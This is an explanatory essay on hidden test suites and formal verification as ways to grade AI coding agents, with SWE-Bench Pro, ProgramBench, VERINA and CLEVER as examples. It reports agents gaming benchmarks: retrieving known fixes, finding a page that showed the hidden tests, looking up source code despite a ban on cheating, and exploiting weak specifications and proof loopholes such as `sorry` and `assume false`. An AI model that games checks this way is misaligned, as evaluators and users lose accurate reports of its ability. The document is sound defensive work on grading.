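*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part benchmark built by the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes scores on them but not the tasks themselves. The remaining 858 resemble the public tasks but come from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps these hidden so that it can later check whether developers have overfitted to the public part.

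Morph (2026), which sells AI coding services, compiled Scale's public and private results in September 2026. Scale had run these four models with the same agent program on both parts.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
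| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All four models did worse on the private code, possibly because the public tasks were contaminated or because start-ups' code is harder to work on. GPT-5.4 fell from second place to fourth. Each private score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so Claude Opus 4.6's drop may be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's is too large for that. A buyer with a private codebase should probably give the private score more weight, whatever caused the drop.

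Some published gaps between public and private scores are misleading because the two scores come from different settings. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page reports that GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, a drop of about 8 points. The same page lists a public score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Scale AI says its original runs stopped after 50 turns or $2 per task, while its later runs allowed 250 turns with no cost limit. Morph compares the 41.8% with the 14.9%, which makes the drop look like 27 points.

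The 858 held-out tasks would allow a cleaner comparison, because Scale chose them to resemble the public ones. But Scale doesn't plan to put those results on its public leaderboards, and the projects' own fixes are online even though the task descriptions are not.

### ProgramBench and the unit of counting

A score on hidden tests also depends on what the grader counts. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild 200 command-line programs, from small utilities to the SQLite database. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and may write in any programming language.

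Another agent wrote the hidden tests by trying inputs on the original program and recording what happened. The researchers discarded tests that the original failed or that a dummy program passed. Nearly 249,000 tests remained, with a median of 770 per program. The design avoids many of the unfair tests found in other benchmarks, because the agent being tested can run the original to check what the program should do.

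When the benchmark came out in May 2026, no model had fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) page, updated on 12 October, gives much higher figures. The table shows the five models with the highest average pass rates, ranked by how many programs they fully reproduced.

| Model | Programs passing every test | Programs passing at least 95% | Average share of tests passed |
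|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 107 | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

The same work by Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore score 87%, 65% or 18.5%. The models' ranking also changes. Claude Fable 5.1 is last of the five by average pass rate but second by programs fully reproduced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 isn't among the five, yet it reproduced 13 programs, more than GPT-6 Astra.

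Passing every test is a strict standard. A program with 770 independent tests has an even chance of passing them all only if its chance of failing each one is about 1 in 1,100. But the average pass rate doesn't show how much the programs vary. Since 130 of Claude Opus 5.5's programs passed at least 95% of their tests, the other 70 must have averaged 72% or less.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues regard the share of tests passed as useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Repeated tests distort that share further. If 50 tests check the same help message and one checks sorting, a program that can't sort still passes 98%. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks modelled on ProgramBench, removes tests that check the same behaviour as others.

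A program that passes every hidden test may still differ from the original. *SpecFirst* (2026) reports that the hidden suites run 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average, so about a fifth of the code goes untested. The original source code is also public, and models may have seen it in training. To check for memorised code, Yang, Lieret and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original. The two strongest Claude models did worse, but all three GPT models improved, so the experiment didn't settle whether the models relied on memorised code.

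### How the answers get out

Every reported score reveals a little about the hidden tests, which makes the voting attack on leaderboards possible. Training a model on scores from a hidden suite reveals much more of the same kind of information.

Agents can also find answers while they work. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, July 2026) describes Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8's work. It judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. The agent usually found the fix on the web, and less often in the project history that came with the task. On another benchmark, an agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests.

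Cursor then removed the histories and blocked most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. About 400 of Claude Opus 4.8's 637 successes had involved retrieval, but its lower score represents only about 103 fewer solved tasks, so it could probably have written a passing fix for most of those 400 anyway.

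Cursor sells a coding agent and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public ones. But it also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall in the study. Some outside evidence supports the finding. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited project histories on 21 of 100 tasks. It also cites an audit in which Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated this way on more than 12% of the tasks reviewed.

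Telling agents not to cheat is not enough to stop them from looking up solutions. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench but prohibited cheating, a panel of nine model judges flagged three of the four on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of those three models' tasks, so reviewing the records afterwards is not a reliable substitute for cutting off access.

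The task description can also reveal what the hidden test will check. In Gallego's experiment, the description named a configuration by accident, and several kernels had special code for it.

OpenAI recommends putting benchmark files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the files and remove them from training data. The string works only if the companies check for it. A stronger defence is to write new tasks whose solutions never appear in public. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks whose reference solutions never enter the public projects.

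### A budget for 1,000 hidden tests

The earlier counting argument gives a rough limit on how many possible submissions a hidden suite can reliably grade. Suppose the suite contains 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use, and the grader wants 95% confidence that no submitted program's pass rate overstates its true rate by more than 10 percentage points. The usual bound for random samples then allows at most e^(2 × 1,000 × 0.1²)/20, or about 24 million, different programs among the developer's possible submissions.

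The developer uses up that allowance faster when the feedback is more detailed. If the grader reports an exact score, there are 1,001 possible values, and the developer could respond to each with a different program. There is then one possible first program, 1,001 possible second programs and about a million possible third programs. A fourth submission would bring the total to about a billion and exceed the allowance, so the limit is three submissions. If the grader reveals only whether a program beat the previous best, the number of possible programs doubles with each submission, and the limit is 24.

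The grader can also set a target in advance, answer "not yet" until a program reaches it, and then retire the suite. Every answer before the end is the same, so each submission adds only one possible sequence of answers.

| What the grader reveals | Submissions allowed, 10-point limit | Submissions allowed, 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 3 | 1 |
| Whether the program beat the previous best | 24 | 3 |
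| "Not yet" until a program reaches the target | About 24 million | 7 |

These budgets guard against the worst possible search, but the record of image classifiers suggests that ordinary developers do far less damage to a test set. The Ladder takes a middle course by reporting only large improvements. A grader who returns the full list of failed tests should assume that the suite is public from then on.

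### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden tests for mistakes. Auditors found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, which they could check only because Scale had published them. Scale checked its private tasks by a similar process, so they may have similar faults, but no one outside the company can find out. A wrong expected answer in a hidden suite can therefore lower scores for years.

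Replacing tests makes it hard to compare results over time. Morph reports that Scale released a second version of its public set on 22 September 2026, with 642 tasks in place of 731. A model that scores 70% on the new version isn't necessarily better than one that scored 65% on the old. Rerunning older models on the new tasks would solve this, but companies withdraw old models, and each run costs money. Vals AI lists a cost of $68 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench, or over $13,000 for all 200 tasks.

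Developers also can't use a hidden test as a guide to fixing the faults it measures. The agents in the AgentSWE experiment, for instance, delivered almost no working software without example cases.

### Projects that keep their own tests private

Some software projects publish their code but not all of their tests. SQLite's code and many of its tests are in the public domain, but its developers sell licenses to another test suite, TH3. TH3's tests take every branch of SQLite's core code in both directions.

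TH3 is kept private for commercial reasons. SQLite's developers run it and fix the bugs it reveals, so it is not a hidden suite for them. It would be one for anyone else who had AI agents write a replacement for SQLite using the public tests.

Copying of this kind has become a concern for other projects. In February 2026, a proposal on the public repository of tldraw, a drawing library, called for moving the project's tests to a private repository. Cloudflare had just used AI to rebuild much of Next.js, a popular web framework, and a thorough public test suite makes such copies easier. After some readers took the proposal as a real decision, Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, explained that it had been more of a joke, because moving the tests would slow down development. His objection is a good one, since outside contributors need tests to check their changes. A project that hides its tests gives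 up that help, and although copying becomes harder, a competitor can still run the program and observe what it does.

### A design with public, hidden and refreshed tests

Suppose a company wants AI agents to write a database engine from a written specification. It could divide the tests into four groups.

1. **Public suite.** This has at least one test for every requirement, along with tests that combine features and tests with invalid input. Agents can run it as often as they like and read every failure.
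2. **Hidden suite.** Someone outside the development team writes 1,000 tests from the same specification and runs them on a machine that the agents can't reach. The team learns only whether a version has reached a target set in advance. Once one does, the tests move to the public suite and new ones replace them.
3. **Refreshed batch.** For each release, a generator produces new queries, and an established database supplies the expected answers. The company runs both the new release and the previous one on the same batch.
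4. **Sealed suite.** An outside reviewer prepares 500 tests, runs them once on the version that the company intends to ship, and publishes them with the results so that others can look for mistakes.

Running both the old and new releases on each refreshed batch separates progress from a change in difficulty. Suppose the old release passed 94% of the spring batch. On the autumn batch, it passes 90% and the new release passes 93%. The new release is 3 points better on the same queries, even though its pass rate is below the old release's spring result. Bug reports from users should go into the public suite but stay out of this comparison, because users found those bugs in the old release, so it would fail nearly all of them.

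The company should report how many versions it submitted to the hidden suite, the share of tests passed, and the share of features for which every test passed. If the program passes 450 of the 500 hidden tests, its pass rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points for inputs of the same kind. The developers can then read the 50 failures and repair the program, but they will need a new hidden suite to test the repaired version.

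## Verified code generation: when a proof replaces the tests

Even a secret test checks only one input. In verified code generation, a language model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification (one written in logic). A checker then accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker has no faults, an accepted program meets its specification on every permitted input, including those no tester would have thought of. Whether the program is useful then depends on the specification.

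### How a checker covers every input

A formal specification has two main parts. The precondition defines which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the output. For the leap-year function, the precondition is that the year is between 1753 and 9999, and the postcondition is that the answer follows the full leap-year rule.

A proof about a loop usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Suppose a program sorts a list by taking its numbers one at a time and inserting each into its proper place in a new list. The invariant is that the new list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the program has taken no numbers and the new list is empty. Inserting the next number in its proper place keeps it true. When the numbers run out, the new list therefore contains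 all of them in order. The argument works for a list of any length, so nobody has to run the program to know that it sorts correctly.

Most of the research uses three tools:

- Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`, then adds invariants and other hints. An automatic solver tries to prove the rest.
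- Verus does the same for programs written in Rust.
- Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERINA* that the kind of solver Dafny uses gives little insight into why a proof failed. Lean shows the intermediate steps, so a model can use them to locate the error and revise its proof.

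### A sorting specification with a loophole

Ascending order alone was too weak a property for testing a sort, and it is also too weak a postcondition. In Dafny, it looks like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Under the `ensures` line, if position i comes before position j in the output, the number at i must be no larger than the number at j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the proof is valid and Dafny accepts the program. The specification is vacuous, meaning it is so weak that a useless program satisfies it.

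A second postcondition closes the loophole:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output must now contain one 1 and two 3s. An empty list contains neither, so Dafny rejects the program.

| Requirement on the output | Outputs allowed for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | Any ordered list, including an empty one |
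| Ascending order, same length as the input | Any ordered list of three numbers, including 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, a rearrangement of the input | Only 1, 3, 3 |
| Strictly ascending order, a rearrangement of the input | None |

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows several for some input. The first two specifications in the table are weak and the third is strong. The last is infeasible, meaning no program can satisfy it, because an input with repeated numbers has no acceptable output.

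A strong specification can still be wrong. If the user wants a list in ascending order, a specification that requires descending order allows only one output for each list, but not the one the user wanted. Researchers therefore also compare a specification with the intended behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification sound if the user would accept every input–output pair it accepts, and complete if it accepts every pair the user would accept. Requiring only ascending order is complete but unsound, while requiring the input's elements in strictly ascending order is sound but incomplete.

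Mistakes in a precondition have the same two effects. Ye and colleagues give the example of a function that removes the item at position k from a list of n items, counting from 0. The correct precondition is k < n. If a model writes k < n − 1, the proof no longer covers the last item, and a program that fails on that item can pass. If it writes k < n + 1, the program must also handle a position beyond the end of the list, so the checker may reject correct programs.

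### What a proof removes and what remains

A proof checker would reject both of the wrong leap-year programs that passed all six public tests. The short rule violates the specification at 1900, and the lookup table violates it at 2028. The checker also has no stored answers for a program to copy.

A proof also stops repeated attempts from inflating the result, because a reliable checker never accepts a program that violates the specification. The remaining risk is a program that meets the specification but is useless. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a search loop could easily find a program that returns an empty list, which is much easier to prove correct than real sorting.

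The proof itself can be incomplete. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, a programmer can write `assume false`, and since anything follows from a false statement, the verifier then accepts whatever comes next. Both are useful during development, but a finished proof must not contain them.

A proof also covers only the requirements written in its specification. *P³* (2026) notes that VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming tasks, sets no limit on running time, so a model can satisfy a specification with a program too slow to use. For example, a program could sort a list by trying every rearrangement until it found one in order. It would meet both postconditions, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements.

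Finally, some parts of the system lie outside the proof. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, on random programs and found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in a front end that the proof didn't cover. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the part in brackets is always 0 or 1, but the compiled program returned false.

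They also found a fault in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number, which can go no lower than −32,768, but the description omitted this limit and the compiler tried to use −44,432. The proof was valid only for the processor as described, so it did not rule out this error. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught it.

Yang and colleagues tested compilers on random programs and found bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler optimises the code, in every compiler except CompCert. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of that code. The results are strong evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover, although the evidence is limited to the parts of C that the random programs used.

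Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system that carried out each request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. When the researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, the broken version still verified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar mistake in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. A routine in FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys, always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the method. The proofs succeeded and the tests for that version passed, but tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

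### How four benchmarks are built and graded

| Benchmark | Language and size | Who supplies the specification | What the model writes | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (2024) | Dafny, 782 programs | Mostly the programs' original authors | Proof hints | 68% |
| VERINA (2025) | Lean, 189 tasks | People, though models also write their own | Code, specification and proof | 4.9% of proofs for the best general-purpose model, in one attempt |
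| CLEVER (2025) | Lean, 161 tasks | People, though models also write their own | Specification, code and two proofs | 1 of 161 tasks |
| Vericoding (2025) | Dafny, Verus and Lean, 12,504 specifications | Earlier benchmarks and documentation, often translated by a language model | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean for nine models combined |

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) sets the narrowest task. It took programs that Dafny could already verify and removed the invariants and other hints. The model had to put back enough of them for Dafny to verify the program again. It could not change a precondition or postcondition, use `assume false`, or switch off verification with `{:verify false}`. The best model succeeded on 68% of the programs, but Dafny could verify 26.9% with no hints, so the model succeeded on about 56% of those that needed them.

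VERINA tests code, specifications and proofs separately and in combination, and rejects any proof that contains `sorry`. To judge a model-written specification, the grader first has another model try to prove it sound and complete relative to the human-written one. If that fails, the grader compares the two specifications on stored test cases and, if necessary, on generated values. A counterexample shows that the model's specification is wrong. If the grader finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it reports only that the property "might hold". In the full task, the model must prove its code correct against the human-written specification. Otherwise it could write the same formula twice, once as the program and once as the specification, and the proof would be trivial.

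*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses proofs instead of tests to judge specifications. The model reads a description in English, writes a specification without seeing the human-written one, and then has to prove the two equivalent. It also has to write a program and prove it correct against the human specification. The human specifications use logical statements that Lean can't execute, so a model can't simply copy them into its program.

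In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal specification and usually no description. They checked the answers for `sorry`, `assume(false)` and altered specifications. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

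Bursuc and colleagues read a small sample of the successful solutions and judged that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated specifications. The reported percentages therefore overstate how often models wrote the intended program. Scores also can't be compared directly across languages, because the tasks differ. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, addressed this by writing the same requirements for 77 classic algorithms in all three languages.

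### Scores in 2026 and errors in the benchmarks

The launch scores are now largely out of date. A year after DafnyBench appeared, Bursuc and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of it. On VERINA, the largest gains have come from agents that repeatedly revise a proof using Lean's error messages. *Eureka* (2026) lists four such systems that prove at least 84.7% of the tasks, while general-purpose models prove less than 20% even with 128 attempts. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents have proved every theorem in VeriContest, a set of contest problems in Rust, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

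Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing and proving whole multi-file projects in Lean, and in August the best configuration fully solved 27 of 43. *AxDafny* (2026) verified 28% of the hard problems in a set of contest tasks. Both results predate the newest models.

Stronger provers have also exposed errors in the benchmarks. In December 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had scored 96.8% on VERINA's proofs. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, explains that it proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved another 23 by finding counterexamples, so about one in eight was false. *Eureka* lists a later system, Aleph Prover, at 100%. No system can prove a false statement, so that score must include disproofs or come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

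CLEVER had more serious problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on all its tasks and found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. Thakur and colleagues reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. In 15 tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". If someone writes "the list has numbers and the result is the largest" instead of "if the list has any numbers, the result is the largest", no program can satisfy the specification for an empty list.

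By CLEVER's original standard, the agents completed up to 59 of the 161 tasks, compared with 1 at launch. The best agent proved its program correct on 72 (92%) of the 78 tasks with sound specifications and no other faults. But agents could often produce a proof even when the specification was flawed. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct on 34 of the tasks that Sosso and colleagues classed as flawed.

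The equivalence proofs had a loophole too. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either, this is automatically true, however different they are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program that satisfies each specification, or comparing the specifications input by input.

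### Programs that verify with almost nothing to prove

When no person supplies the specification, a program can be "verified" without being proved correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that software translates into Python. On HumanEval's short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The expected results appeared only as statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Dafny had still proved some useful facts, such as that the code would finish, but not that it gave the right answer.

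Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. That figure understates quality, because a good postcondition can state the requirement directly, but it can also include postconditions that refer to a definition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires such a reference in every program, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures could come from faulty tests rather than weak specifications.

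Silva and colleagues' tool can prove that a specification is weak. It makes small changes to a verified program and looks for a version that still verifies but gives a different output on some permitted input. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1.

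To prove that a specification is strong, the tool calls the program twice on the same input and has Dafny prove from the specification alone, without using the code, that the two outputs are equal. For sorting, Dafny would have to prove that two ordered rearrangements of the same list are identical.

The researchers applied both methods to 3,910 programs from two existing benchmarks. In one, a language model had deliberately written a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among that benchmark's files with a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People had labelled the other benchmark and made the same mistake 19 times in 218 programs. A weak specification isn't always faulty, since some tasks have several acceptable answers, but the ladder problem has only one.

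A high proof rate can hide incomplete specifications. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.7-Code succeeded exactly as often on Rust tasks with its own specifications as with the reference ones, although its own covered substantially fewer requirements.

### Using tests to check the specification

Someone still has to check that the formal specification matches what people want, usually by testing it. VERINA's grader falls back on test cases when a proof fails. VeriContest turns each postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. *AxDafny* translates verified programs into Python and runs the original contest tests. A weak test suite can therefore let through a weak specification, and a wrong program can then have a valid proof.

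Tests of a specification need wrong outputs, called negative tests, as well as right ones. A postcondition for sorting that requires only ascending order accepts every correctly sorted list, but it also accepts an empty list, or 0, 0, 0, as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3. Tests that use only correct outputs would never reveal this flaw. VERINA has a median of 12 negative tests per task, which its developers made by altering correct cases.

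Another way to check a specification is to have agents try to write programs that satisfy it without solving the task, as in *SWE-Proof* (2026). For one Django bug, the agents submitted 20 candidates, of which 19 reached the verifier and none exposed a weakness. An earlier version of the same specification had accepted two incorrect programs. These attacks test a specification more stringently than a list of wrong outputs does, but they don't prove it correct.

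A specification still leaves less to test than a program does, because it can be much shorter and doesn't change while a search loop tries new versions of the code. In VERINA, the median specification is four lines and the median program is nine. But tests written to catch one familiar mistake in a specification can miss a different one, just as they can in a program.

### Rules for grading a proof

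A grader should treat the proof as an untrusted submission, whether a person or a program wrote it. The following rules would prevent most of the failures above.

1. **Fix the statement.** The grader keeps its own copy of the specification and inserts only the submitted code and proof. Silva and colleagues' validator regenerates the whole file and rejects a submission if anything outside the permitted blocks differs by a single byte.
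2. **List every assumption.** The grader rejects `sorry`, `assume` and any other unproved claim, and publishes the axioms that each proof uses. The VeriContest proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. **Check that the specification permits something.** At least one input must meet the precondition, and at least one working program must satisfy the postcondition. Silva and colleagues also add `assert false` to the end of their proofs of strength. If Dafny can prove that, the assumptions contradict each other and the result is worthless.
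4. **Test the specification in secret.** The tests should include wrong outputs and complete wrong programs. People who did not write the specification should prepare them.
5. **Recheck independently.** Someone runs the checker again on a clean machine, with a fixed version of the tool, instead of relying on the agent's report.
6. **Run the finished program.** Ordinary tests can reveal slow code, faults in the compiler or libraries, and misunderstandings that the specification shares.

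The policy on axioms can change a published score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a sample under the benchmark's own rules, but 96 under a stricter policy on axioms. At a lower effort setting, the figures were 100 and 89.

Benchmark authors also need to remove tasks with bad specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used three of the vericoding benchmark's Lean collections, 423 problems in total, and excluded the rest because of their specifications.

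### Why most software will still rely on tests

Proofs used to take too much work for most projects. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 took more than 20 person-years. Smaller programs took much less effort, but the amount was hard to predict. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) describes ten algorithms and data structures for which the specifications and proofs took 1.14 times as much code as the programs and their tests.

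AI has reduced the work of writing a proof far more than the work of deciding what to prove. For CLEVER, people spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it, or about 107 hours for 161 small exercises. Half of the specifications still contained errors. A web browser or an accounting system has thousands of requirements, many of them vague or likely to change. Each change can mean revising both the specification and the proof, whereas adding a test for a reported bug takes a few minutes.

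The extra work is easiest to justify for code that has a precise, stable specification and whose failures are serious, such as encryption routines or a compiler's optimisations. For other code, a formal specification can be useful without a proof, because developers can use its postconditions as the properties in property-based tests. If the program later becomes important enough to verify, they can start from that specification.
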